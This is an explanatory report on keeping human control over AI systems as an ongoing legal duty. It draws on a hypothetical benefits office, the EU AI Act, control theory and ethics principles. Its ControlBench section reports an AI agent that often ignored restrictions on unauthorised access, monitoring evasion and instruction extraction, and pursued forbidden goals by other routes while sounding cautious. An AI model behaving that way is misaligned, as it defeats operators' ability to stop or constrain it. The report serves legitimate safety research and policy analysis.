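# Human control over AI as a continuing legal duty: who decides whether and how AI is used

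## The decisions at stake and the people who make them

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people to decide whether an AI system runs, what it does and when it stops. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control exists if someone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control exists if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so.

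Suppose a city benefits office buys an AI system to sort incoming claims. The system reads each claim and marks it for payment, for a request for more documents, or for an investigator. The contract lets the office switch the system off at any time, the off switch works, and no law forbids it. Some years later, the caseworkers who sorted claims by hand have retired or moved on. The office did not replace them, and the newer staff have only worked with claims the software had already sorted. The head of the office then finds a good reason to switch the system off, but it stays on because without it claims would pile up within days and people would miss their rent.

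The office kept its legal right but became unable to use it, without anyone deciding that this should happen. This fits Rosenbacke and colleagues' description of control as something that organisations give away "one delegation at a time".

The office is invented, but its problems are common. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) lists the loss of manual skills among the known effects of automation, along with the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who only monitor a process become less able to take it over. *Between Hype and Reality* (Chu, 2026) says that city governments already use AI, and that their progress depends on the strength of their workforce and operations. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which handles benefit claims from former soldiers, have said that AI will not replace human claims processors. *AI won't replace human claims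 processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress still worry about staffing levels, and that one of them, Nikki Budzinski, said some employees had reported incorrect information from the claims technology. The two complaints are connected because an agency that wants to stop using a system over its errors needs enough staff to do the work without it.

### From model to daily use

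A large developer trained the general-purpose model behind the product in the benefits office. Such an AI model can perform many different tasks, and other firms build it into their own products. A smaller software company adapted this one to benefit claims and sold the finished system to the city. A caseworker now opens the system's list every morning, and a claimant who will probably never see the software waits for a payment.

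The EU's 2024 AI Act has names for most of these parties. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a provider is a company or body that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the software company is the provider of the system. The Act calls the software company a "downstream provider" because its system contains a model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, here the city office. One body can be both provider and deployer. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) points out that a public body that builds its own classifier on a bought-in model may itself be the provider.

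A regulator is a public authority with the power to check these parties or restrict what they do. Under the Act, regulators include national market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and the AI Office, through which the European Commission helps supervise AI systems and general-purpose models.

The caseworker is the user in the everyday sense, the individual who works with the system. But the Commission's original proposal of 2021 used "user" for what the law now calls the "deployer". EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prints that proposal beside the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, which replace that one word and leave the rest of the definition unchanged. According to a law-firm note on JD Supra, the word was changed because "user" had counter-intuitively meant the body under whose authority the system operates. A commentary from 2022 on the duties of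 "users" is therefore about the city office, not the caseworker. Some newer writing uses the terms differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) keeps "user" for the organisation that puts the system to work and uses "deployer" for the intermediate firm that adapts the model for a particular purpose.

The claimant is the affected person, someone an AI system helps to make a decision about. Parliament wanted to define the term as any person or group "subject to or otherwise affected by an AI system". The final Article 3 does not define it, although its definition of AI literacy mentions affected persons.

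The organisations in this chain do not share knowledge well. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how people will use them. The firms in the middle adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but are often smaller and less technically capable. The organisation at the end understands its own work best, but may never hear of a weakness that a firm earlier in the chain has found. Commercial confidentiality prevents firms from sharing some of this knowledge. Other risks arise only when components from different firms are combined, so no single firm has knowledge of them to pass on.

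### Four decisions

A decision right is recognised authority to settle a given question. Someone who may only recommend, object or ask for a delay does not hold one, even if their objections carry weight in practice. Yorke, who analysed 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services, treats decision-making as one function of governance, covering who decides whether, when and how a body uses AI, and who approves, pauses or stops it. To examine control, it helps to split that function into four decisions, because different people can take them and each requires different knowledge.

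The first decision is whether to release the system. The developer decides whether to offer the model, and the software company decides whether to sell the claims system. The law can also give a regulator or an outside inspection body a say, but often does not. Yorke notes that for many high-risk systems (those in uses that the EU AI Act lists as needing strict safeguards, such as hiring or access to benefits), the provider assesses its own product. For the most advanced models, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, independent evaluators can examine a model and give warnings but cannot stop its release. Whoever decides on release needs to know what the system can do, how it fails, and what misuse to expect, but cannot know how many experienced caseworkers a particular city will still employ in five years.

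An organisation then decides whether to adopt the system. In the city, this decision might fall to the council, the head of the benefits office or, less desirably, a purchasing department that treats the system as just another software contract. A national government could also decide for every city. The people deciding need to know how well the system handles claims like their own, what the alternatives are, and what it would take to stop using it. They may have little information. Yorke found that the British government's template for public transparency records lets public bodies leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf products. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that other people have usually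 settled much about a system before the organisation acquires it, and that the effects of their choices may become visible only in real-world use.

How staff use the system also depends on many small decisions. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a proposal for labelling AI outputs by the evidence behind them, lists matters that no output format can settle for a deployer. These include which decisions the system may inform and which it must not, who reviews outputs and with what authority, and what happens to outputs that the system marks as uncertain. Managers decide most of these matters and caseworkers decide the rest, while the provider influences the choices of both through default settings.

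An experiment by Yorke shows that such technical settings can greatly change how many answers are sent to a person for review. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, sort 1,200 questions from the British Parliament into 21 policy topics under eight reasonable set-ups. Agreement with human coders ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. The same rule for sending doubtful answers to a human reviewer flagged 0.9% of answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another. Part of that gap may come from the way Yorke extracted the confidence scores, which does not always capture confidence in the final answer, and results for parliamentary questions may not carry over to benefit claims. Still, an office manager who approves "human review of uncertain cases" could be approving almost no review or a great deal of it. To choose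 well, the manager would need to know which outputs reach a person and whether that person has time to read them.

Finally, someone has to decide whether use continues. The head of the office can end it, and so can the provider, by retiring the product. A regulator or a court may have power to order a stop. The EU AI Act removes the choice in some circumstances by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to suspend use under specified risk conditions. Release has a launch date, adoption has a contract to sign, and new working rules have a start date, but no similar event prompts a decision about continued use, so use continues if nobody raises the question.

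It also requires the most knowledge, since the system, the caseload and the office can all have changed since anyone last checked. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a study of how people take part in running AI systems, describes the deployer's cycle of planning, use and inspection as taking place within a longer period in which the provider remains responsible for design and updates. The office may therefore be reviewing a product that the provider is still changing. It also needs to know what would happen to its claimants the day after it shut the system down.

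Providers and deployers can disagree about any of these decisions, and there is no consensus on who should prevail when they do. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) proposes that providers keep strong authority over the release of the most capable models, and that the final decision on a concrete action belong to the organisation that authorises it and bears the consequences.

### Deciding a claim and deciding who decides claims

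A caseworker who rejects the system's suggestion and pays a claim decides that case, but not whether a machine should be sorting claims at all. She could overturn half of the system's suggestions this year and still have no say over whether it is used next year. The council could withdraw the system without reading any of the claims.

The difference between deciding a case and deciding whether and how AI is used is easy to miss because the phrase "a human makes the final decision" seems to cover both. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that meaningful human control requires understanding, working means of intervention and traceable responsibility, as well as a right to operate the system. A caseworker might have all of these when she decides a claim but have no such control over whether and how AI is used in her work.

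Legal safeguards divide along the same line. The EU AI Act's right to an explanation covers certain decisions about individuals, so it helps a claimant question one outcome. Yorke distinguishes checking that a product meets technical requirements from independently authorising a public body's particular use of it. The Act provides for such authorisation for specified police uses of biometric identification, but Yorke found no general equivalent for ordinary sorting and classification. In the benefits office, a claimant may therefore be able to challenge a refusal even though nobody outside the office has approved the use of software to sort claims.

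### Three kinds of duty

A law that aims to keep people in control can impose different kinds of duty, which fire safety rules illustrate. A design duty requires someone to build a thing with certain features, such as an emergency exit with a door that opens outwards. A procedural duty requires someone to carry out and document certain steps, repeatedly if the law says so. For example, the occupier of a building may have to hold fire drills and keep a record of them. *Protecting Your Escape Routes*, Merseyside Fire and Rescue Service's advice to businesses in north-west England, recommends a drill at least once a year and regular checks that exits are clear and the emergency lighting works. A rule that everyone must get out alive would be a duty to reach a result.

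Each of these fire-safety duties can fail where another would work. An exit that passed inspection is useless if boxes block it, and a yearly drill can become a routine walk to the car park that teaches nobody anything. A duty to get everyone out directly addresses the outcome that matters, but the authorities learn of a breach only after a fire, and a careless occupier doesn't breach the duty if no fire happens.

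For the benefits office, a design duty would require an off switch. A procedural duty might require the office to practise working without the system at set intervals, and to record and fix any problems. A duty of result would require that claimants receive their money on time even when the system is down.

Technical standards for AI currently focus heavily on process, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes standards based on outcomes instead. A public body would first set an acceptable failure rate for each category of high-risk AI, much as aviation works to one failure in a billion. A system would then have to be shown to meet that rate before deployment. This requirement has the precision of a duty of result, but it applies before the system is deployed rather than throughout its use.

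This report examines the thesis that controllability should be subject to a procedural duty for as long as an AI system is in use, in addition to any design duty that applies before release. Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, limit, override or stop the system and can choose not to use it. Under such a duty, the organisations that hold the decision rights would have to show at intervals that they can still exercise them, and someone outside those organisations would have the power to check.

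## Controllability as a property of an AI system

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has had an exact test for controllability since Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. The test fits only simple systems, but it shows clearly how an operator can lose control even though nobody has touched the controls.

### The rank condition

Take a system that changes in steps, and suppose that n numbers describe it completely at any moment. The standard model is

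x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here t counts the steps, and x(t) is the list of n numbers at step t, which engineers call the system's state. The input u(t) is the operator's choice at that step, such as the position of a lever. B is a matrix (a table of numbers) that gives the input's immediate effect on each part of the state. A is a matrix with n rows and n columns that describes how, without any input, each part of the state at one step affects every part at the next.

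The system is controllable if an operator can bring it from any state to any other in a finite number of steps. If every number in the state starts at zero, the state after one step is Bu(0). After two steps it is ABu(0) + Bu(1), because A multiplies the result of the first input and the operator adds a second. After n steps the state is a combination of the columns of B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, in amounts that the operator chooses. The system is therefore controllable if the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a combination of the others. Here it is the number of independent directions in which the operator can move the state, and taking more than n steps adds no new directions.

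Suppose a heating and cooling unit is in one room, and a fan blows some of that room's air through a duct into a second room. The state has two numbers, which are how many degrees warmer each room is than the outside air. Let A have the rows (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.5), and let B = (1, 0). Every hour, each room keeps half of its extra warmth, and the second room also gains 0.3 degrees for every extra degree in the first. The second entry of B is zero because the unit directly heats or cools only the first room.

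Multiplying A by B gives (0.5, 0.3), so [B, AB] has the columns (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.3). Neither column is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the operator can set both rooms with one dial. If she wants the first room 8 degrees warmer than outside and the second 3 degrees warmer, she adds 10 degrees in the first hour, which puts the rooms at 10 and 0. In the next hour she adds 3. The first room is then at 5 + 3 = 8, and the duct has brought the second to 3.

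Now someone blocks the duct, and 0.3 becomes 0. AB becomes (0.5, 0), which is half of B, so the rank falls to 1. The dial still heats the first room exactly as before, so an inspector who checked only the dial would find nothing wrong. But the second room loses half of its remaining warmth every hour, whatever the operator does. She lost control of that room through a change in A, the system itself, while B, which describes the dial, stayed the same.

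The rank condition is all or nothing, so a system can pass it and still be beyond the control of any real operator. If dust nearly blocks the duct and 0.3 falls to 0.001, the rank is still 2, but the operator would have to heat the first room by 3,000 degrees to warm the second by 3 degrees within two hours. It therefore makes more sense to treat controllability as a matter of degree.

### Where the analogy with AI stops

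The calculation works because the operator knows A and B and both stay fixed. Generative AI models have no such known, fixed A and B. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes them as having billions to trillions of parameters, responding in strongly nonlinear ways and running on several time scales at once, from a single word fragment to a long exchange with a user. Amo Alonso and Pavone still think control theory can help. They point out that engineers never described a jet engine completely either, but measured a few important quantities and corrected them while the engine ran.

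*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition of controllability to models whose inner workings the tester cannot write down. The user's prompt replaces the lever, and the tester scores each answer on some scale, such as how formal it is. The model is controllable over a range of scores if the user can reach all of them from any opening of the conversation. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues required this for only 90% of openings. They asked three small language models for stories of a given formality and told each model after every attempt how far it had missed. None of the models was fully controllable within five turns when the first request contained no examples, but two were when it contained five.

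Larger models within one family were more controllable, so these results may understate how well people can steer today's much larger systems. But the largest model Cheng and colleagues tested in that family, with 14 billion parameters, still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the formality at random would miss by 0.33 on average.

Even a perfect mathematical description of the model would leave out the person controlling it. In the formula, u(t) is just a number, and the result is the same whether the head of the benefits office, the software company or an intruder chose it. The formula doesn't include who is allowed to choose u(t) or whether that person would know when to act. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses cybernetics and management theory to fill part of this gap. It holds that whoever is in control must be able to set goals and needs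 a working loop of observation and correction, as well as "requisite variety", meaning a range of responses wide enough for the range of disturbances they face. People can lack any of these even when the AI is not very capable, so the paper holds that they can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence.

ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver", and grades it in four classes. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that this definition presupposes an attentive driver, so it cannot apply directly to a car that drives without one. Controllability in this sense is a property of the car and driver together, and it can disappear even when the brakes work perfectly.

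### Control and oversight

Legal texts often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish them by timing and level. Control consists of operational measures taken before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the event, at the level of management and policy, or both, and serves to detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to avoid the next one. In the benefits office, a software rule that blocks payments above a certain sum is control, as is requiring a caseworker to approve each refusal before it takes effect. A monthly audit of refusals is oversight, as is an appeal.

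The distinction between control and oversight is not always sharp. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspection is a control if managers treat the inspector as part of the line, and oversight if they treat the inspector as an outsider who checks what the line has made. They accept that managers have to choose, and ask them to document the choice. The distinction is still useful because oversight cannot prevent harm without some means of control. An alarm that flags strange decisions, for example, helps only if someone can then stop them.

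Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge on the spot what to allow. Software limits are enough on their own only if the designers have described every situation in which the limits must hold. Designers do this for a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for a person to supervise. According to Manheim and Homewood, a person exercising control needs attention, training, suitable incentives, a usable interface and outputs they can interpret. Control also fails if harm occurs before the person can understand the problem and react.

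Oversight depends above all on detecting failures, and an overseer who does not understand the system will miss them. Late detection can be enough if someone can still undo the damage, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent transfer, but not if a family has already lost its home because its benefit was wrongly stopped. For organisations with no better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: the share of cases reviewed, the share of failures detected in those cases and the share of detected failures corrected. If caseworkers review 40% of the sorted claims, notice half of the errors in them and correct 90% of those, the office repairs only 18% of all errors, assuming that errors are spread evenly across claims.

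According to Manheim and Homewood, no existing method gives designers dependable control over a system if its context keeps changing or nobody has limited what it may do. They mention that research on provably reliable models of a system's surroundings might one day change this. Live monitoring does little when a language model rewrites parts of complex software, because even the software's developers often do not know what a change will do. Tests and formal proofs can help in that case. They consider it unclear whether robust control of the most advanced AI is possible at all. Risks that nobody has thought of also undermine any plan that begins with a list of risks.

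They are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems and cautious about everything else. Their argument is based on a literature review, so it identifies where supervision should fail but not how often it does. In practice, it means that a developer or deployer has to make a case that the supervision is sufficient for a particular risk, and saying that a human is in the loop is not enough.

### The technical specification TS 8200

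ISO and IEC, two organisations that publish international standards, give a more technical account in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200. This technical specification is for organisations that develop or use AI systems, and it covers a system's whole life cycle. It is mainly guidance and is not legally binding by itself.

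TS 8200 defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. To be controllable, the system must present its state well enough for the controller to control it, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. Control theorists treat these as separate properties and call the ability to work out a system's state from outside "observability". Requiring both makes sense because a caseworker who cannot see that the system is misrouting claims has no reason to stop it.

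Much of the specification breaks an intervention into parts that engineers can design and test. A control point is a place in the system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch. Control is transferred when one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The transfer takes time and other resources, and either controller may be uncertain during it, so designers should plan it carefully. They should also identify the system's distinct states. Each state should be meaningful for the task, be reachable through defined operations, last long enough for a test and be visible to qualified people, for example through logs.

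ISO/IEC TS 8200 counts uncertain states as unsafe. It uses the term "out of control state" only for an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for example because a connection has failed. It also contains separate requirements for systems that keep learning during use, a scale of controllability levels, and procedures for testing controllability, including retrospective validation.

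The system in the benefits office could meet both of the basic conditions, since its screen shows whether it is running and the off switch works. But controllability is only what TS 8200 calls "a technical prerequisite of human oversight". The controller can be an authorised human "or another external agent", so it could be a second piece of software. The text "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". It also notes that ISO/IEC's standard on AI risk management uses "control" in a different sense, for an organisation's ability to restrict risky activities. An organisation could therefore follow TS 8200 without settling who may order a stop, or whether staff could take over the work the next morning.

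### ControlBench

A system that can accept a stop instruction can still fail to follow one that conflicts with its task. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, tested for this in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. They define controllability as a system's ability to "remain reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable" by explicit signals while it runs, and to remain as useful as usual when nobody sends such a signal.

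Li and colleagues distinguish controllability from alignment, the training of models to follow human preferences and safety rules. Alignment makes good behaviour more likely, but it does not ensure that a system will yield when someone with authority intervenes. To the objection that a better-aligned model would also obey a stop order, they reply that control matters when a system's default behaviour turns out to be unsafe or contested, and that people need some way to intervene as long as alignment is imperfect.

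Their benchmark, ControlBench, consists of 900 tasks, with 150 in each of six categories:

- keeping unauthorised access to a computer system
- tampering with trusted software
- running unauthorised commands
- extracting hidden instructions or private settings
- evading rules and monitoring
- gathering information about internal systems

Each task combines an objective with a restriction, a behaviour that the agent must not complete, and a criterion for judging the result. Li and colleagues used language models to generate candidate tasks and a model to filter them, and then people revised the tasks and selected the final set.

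The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as its model. The researchers kept it in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys. Another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read the full record of each run and judged whether the agent had materially advanced the forbidden behaviour. An agent that took dangerous steps and then refused could still fail. The researchers tested the agent alone, then with publicly available safety "skills" (written instructions that constrain its behaviour), and finally with software that selects such skills automatically. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent did not yield.

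| Setting | All tasks | Gathering internal information | Keeping unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| With public safety skills | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| With automatic skill selection | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

In many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added cautious language and kept pursuing the same goal by a different route. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often treat control signals, which should bind them, as preferences voiced in conversation.

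The experiment gives good reason to doubt that added written instructions make this agent controllable, but it is weaker evidence about agents in general. It tested only one model, and OpenAI has since released newer ones. The agent alone had 900 seconds and up to eight retries, while the versions with skills had 600 seconds and up to five, so the shorter sessions may explain part of the small improvement. The selection criteria also allowed tasks whose restriction was only implicit, and several published examples are harmful requests split into innocent-looking steps. Such tasks mostly measure whether an agent refuses bad requests, and an agent that does badly at that might still stop when its operator tells it to.

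Every task was high-risk, so the results do not cover ordinary usefulness, which is part of the definition. An agent that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The researchers did not test a stop mechanism outside the agent, such as a supervisor who shuts down its container or withdraws its passwords. They propose a separate software layer that would check each action before it happens and keep a stop order in force across later steps, but this is a design target they have not built. They acknowledge that ControlBench also leaves out robots, finance and critical infrastructure.

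### How a passed test goes out of date

If the city's system had passed a well-designed test of this kind, the result would be evidence only about the version tested, with the tools, settings and kinds of input used in the test. Cheng and colleagues say that their own method's guarantees hold only for the inputs, starting points and measure of success that the tester chose.

They also calculate how many trials a guarantee requires. Suppose each outcome falls into one of N classes, and a tester wants to see every class that occurs with probability p or more. If she accepts a risk δ of missing one, she needs at least log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) trials for a given starting point, and never fewer than N. With two classes (safe and unsafe), a risk of 5% and p = 1%, she needs 368 trials. If all of them are safe, she can be 95% confident that unsafe outcomes occur less than 1% of the time.

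That is useful, but an office with 10,000 similar claims a month could still have dozens of unsafe outcomes. The confidence also depends on the trials having the same system and the same mix of inputs as later use. If either changes, the 368 trials no longer represent current use.

An update to the model is the closest parallel to the blocked duct. The office's off switch and settings page look the same afterwards, but their effect on the system may have changed. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that alignment achieved through training is not robust to small changes in a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Customers can cause such changes too. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a user who reverses a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further. An update can also make a system easier to control, so the office won't know which has happened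 until someone tests the system again.

New tools can make an earlier test of human control inadequate, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the office has confirmed that an operator can stop the system from issuing payments, and the software company then lets the system email claimants. The operator can still stop payments, but nobody has built or tested a way to stop the emails. Testing only the new tool may not be enough either. In ControlBench, agents that met a restriction often looked for another way to reach the same goal, and each added tool gives them more ways to try.

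Changes to settings look minor but can matter just as much. Two of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested became fully controllable only when the first request included examples, so editing a standard prompt could determine whether a model passes or fails. Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions suggests that human review can nearly disappear in the same way.

An AI system can become harder to control when its surroundings change, even if the product does not. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger taking over when heavy rain blinds the sensors. The plan fails if parents use the car to send their children to school alone. Another car might pull over and wait for instructions, but if it is carrying only parcels, nobody will notice that it has stopped. Staff can also lose the skill to work without a system or come to depend on its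 supplier, and testing the software will not detect these changes.

Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that no training procedure can list in advance all the users, tasks and surroundings that a model will meet. They propose feedback control, in which a mechanism measures the model's behaviour as it runs and corrects it immediately. If this worked well, it would weaken the case for repeated testing, because the system would adjust to many changes without human help. Some repeated testing would still be justified, because the mechanism corrects only what its designers chose to measure, and an update to the model could also disrupt the mechanism.

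A full test after every small change would be expensive, and much of it would be wasted. Manheim and Homewood's template for documenting supervision can help an organisation decide which changes to test. For each method of control, the organisation records the conditions the method depends on, how it can fail, and when and how someone will review it. An office that has recorded "works only while the system's sole action is to issue payments" can see that the email tool requires a new test and a redesigned logo does not. But the office can check only the changes it knows about, and if the model runs on the provider's computers, the provider can replace it without the office noticing.

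## The choice whether to use AI at all

The benefits office could retest its claims system after every update, and the system could pass each time, without anyone asking whether software should sort claims at all. Five statements of AI ethics from 2017 to 2021 all hold that humans should decide whether to hand a decision to AI, but they are much less clear about which humans should make that choice.

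### Five statements of the principle

The oldest of the five is one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, developed them with participants in a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. Under this principle, humans should "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and the systems should serve objectives that humans have chosen. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, asked several researchers what that means in practice. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, found it unclear what would violate the principle, because people build AI systems and so in some sense delegate everything the systems decide. He took it to mean that people should consciously choose which decisions machines make. For example, the operator of a walking robot has accepted that the robot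 will choose where each foot lands.

Greene's reading of the principle does rule something out. Suppose the software company sends the benefits office an update that closes any claim with documents missing after 30 days, and turns this function on by default. Someone at the company chose to let software close claims, but nobody at the office, which has the authority over claims, made that choice.

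*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compares six sets of AI principles, including Asilomar's, with the four principles of bioethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. In medicine, autonomy is patients' right to decide about their own treatment. They mostly lose it against their will, when they no longer have the mental capacity to decide, whereas people who adopt AI willingly give up some of their power to decide. The paper therefore proposes a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people keep the power to settle which decisions they will take themselves and may hand over others when there are overriding reasons, such as efficacy. They must also be able to take a decision back, as a pilot does by switching off the autopilot. To choose sensibly between the AI and themselves, they need to know how it would act in their place.

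*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, describes three approaches to human oversight. In the human-in-the-loop approach, a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the guidelines describe as often neither possible nor desirable. In the human-on-the-loop approach, a person can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. In the human-in-command approach, a person oversees the system's overall activity, including its effects on society and the economy, and decides when and how to use it. Deciding not to use it therefore counts as a form of oversight. The web text *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats these definitions, and Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) still list all three approaches. The EU AI Act adopted part of the human-in-command idea by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system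 be able to disregard its output.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. The Recommendation is not binding, as AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* points out. It states that people will sometimes rely on AI for reasons of efficacy, but that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". It also has two provisions that the decide-to-delegate model lacks. The first is that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI. The second is that people must justify the choice to use an AI system by showing that the method is proportionate to a legitimate aim, respects human rights and has a sound scientific basis. They do not have to justify a choice not to use AI.

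The Chinese central government's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) are the most specific of the five. They list rights to choose whether to accept an AI service, to withdraw from interaction with AI at any time, and to suspend an AI system's operation at any time. Under the Norms, suppliers should offer users a simple way to enter or quit "the AI mode" and provide alternatives for vulnerable groups as needed. People and organisations that use AI should respect the right of others not to use it. But the Norms contain no penalties and no procedure for claiming these rights.

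### Which humans choose

The Asilomar principle refers only to "humans", so a single developer could satisfy it by deciding on everyone's behalf to delegate something. Floridi and colleagues start from the individual patient but acknowledge that the capacity to decide is unequally distributed, and that a small fraction of humanity designs technology that is changing life for nearly everyone else. They also recommend that governments use public participation to work out which tasks nobody should delegate to AI, so that society as a whole would make the choice for those tasks.

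"Human-in-command" suits an organisation best, because only someone in charge of a system can oversee all of its activity. The same guidelines give individuals a narrower protection, the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. UNESCO addresses its member states and says that human oversight includes public oversight. But it also wants individuals to remain free in their lifestyle choices, including "the optional use of AI systems".

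The Norms apply to companies and other organisations as well as to natural persons, and they count procurement as a form of use. The city office that buys the claims system is therefore a user. It has as good a claim as any other user to the rights to accept a service and to withdraw from it, although in the Chinese text these sound like rights of the individual. The right to suspend a system has to belong in practice to the organisation or to a public authority, because if every individual held it, one claimant could halt payments for the whole city.

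These holders can want incompatible things. Suppose the city council adopts the claims system and a claimant asks for a person to sort her claim instead. Either the council has to pay for a manual service it meant to replace, or she has no choice. A caseworker who refuses to open the system's list substitutes her own decision for the council's. A national parliament that bans such systems overrules the council, along with any claimants who would have preferred a quick automated answer. The principle that humans should choose does not settle any of these disputes, because each one is between humans.

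The choices of individuals and organisations can also support each other. If an office receives 10,000 claims a month and 5% of claimants ask for a human, caseworkers sort 500 of those claims by hand. The office then keeps some staff who could take over if it switched the system off.

### The argument from autonomy

The five texts mostly assert the principle without deriving it. One argument for it extends the bioethical idea that Floridi and colleagues start from:

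1. People are entitled to make the significant decisions about their own lives.
2. Whether to make such a decision oneself or leave it to someone or something else is also a significant decision about one's own life.
3. If an AI system takes over the decision without the person's agreement, or she cannot take it back, then someone else has made that choice for her.
4. Therefore people are entitled to choose whether to delegate such decisions to AI, and to reverse the choice later.

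The argument works well for a patient who can choose between an AI system's advice and a doctor's, but it is weaker when the decision was not the person's to make.

Suppose a manager orders a caseworker to use the claims system. The claims concern other people's lives, and employers usually decide which tools their staff use. But Floridi and colleagues note that work is often tied to identity and self-esteem, and that AI can quickly devalue old skills. These are good reasons to consult and train her, but hardly enough to give her a veto. She would have a better case if the software also scored her performance or set her shifts, because those decisions are about her own working life.

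A claimant whose benefits office offers no human alternative is in a different position. The decision matters greatly to her, but a caseworker used to make it, so the software has not taken a decision away from her. She may have lost the chance to explain herself to someone who can respond. UNESCO's Recommendation would partly remedy this by letting people make their case to a designated member of staff with the power to review and correct the decision. The conclusion that she is entitled to a human from the start requires another premise, such as that a state exercising power over someone owes her a person's attention. Many people would accept that premise, and it is especially plausible for public services because a claimant, unlike a bank's customer, cannot go elsewhere. But it is a premise about respect, and it does not follow from the right to delegate one's own decisions.

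Some firms cannot compete without AI. Suppose a small translation agency's rivals have halved their prices by using it. An agency has no life of its own to direct, so any autonomy at stake belongs to its owners and staff. They are free to refuse AI, but the agency would then go out of business. Floridi and colleagues would let them delegate for reasons of efficacy, but here the pressure comes from competitors' use of AI, and each agency that adopts it adds to that pressure. All the agencies could end up using AI in a way that none would have chosen if they had been able to decide together. An individual right to refuse does little for them. The remedy, if there is one, is a rule that binds the whole trade, and a public authority would then make the choice for them.

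### The argument from responsibility

Greene gave a different basis for the Asilomar principle, calling it "a specification of what follows from the more general idea of responsibility". Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, also told Conn that without human control it could be unclear who is responsible, although Lin did not think that every decision requires such control. Written out, the argument might run:

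1. For every decision that seriously affects others, some person or organisation should answer.
2. An AI system cannot answer for its decisions.
3. Nobody can fairly be held to answer for an AI system's decisions without having chosen to delegate them and having been able to refuse.
4. Therefore, behind every such decision by an AI system, there must be some person or organisation that chose to delegate it and could have refused.

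UNESCO and the Chinese central government both endorse the claim that AI cannot answer for itself. The Norms call human beings "the ultimate liable subjects". The claim about fairness is easier to attack, because the law often makes people pay for harm they did not choose. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. A state could make every deployer pay for its AI system's errors, whether or not the deployer had a real alternative. That would compensate the victims, but it would not show that anyone had acted wrongly. The argument is therefore sound when applied to blame but much weaker when applied to compensation.

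Another difficulty is that operators may not know what they are delegating. Greene asked how anyone can delegate to a flexible, open-ended system "without delegating everything". An employee told to "go figure it out" understands that this does not include breaking the law or spending all the company's money on a small problem. An AI agent given the same instruction may take steps that its operator never considered. The operator chose to delegate the task, but not necessarily those steps. If responsibility depends on choice, the office has to delegate tasks narrow enough that it can foresee what the system might do, or set firm limits on broader ones.

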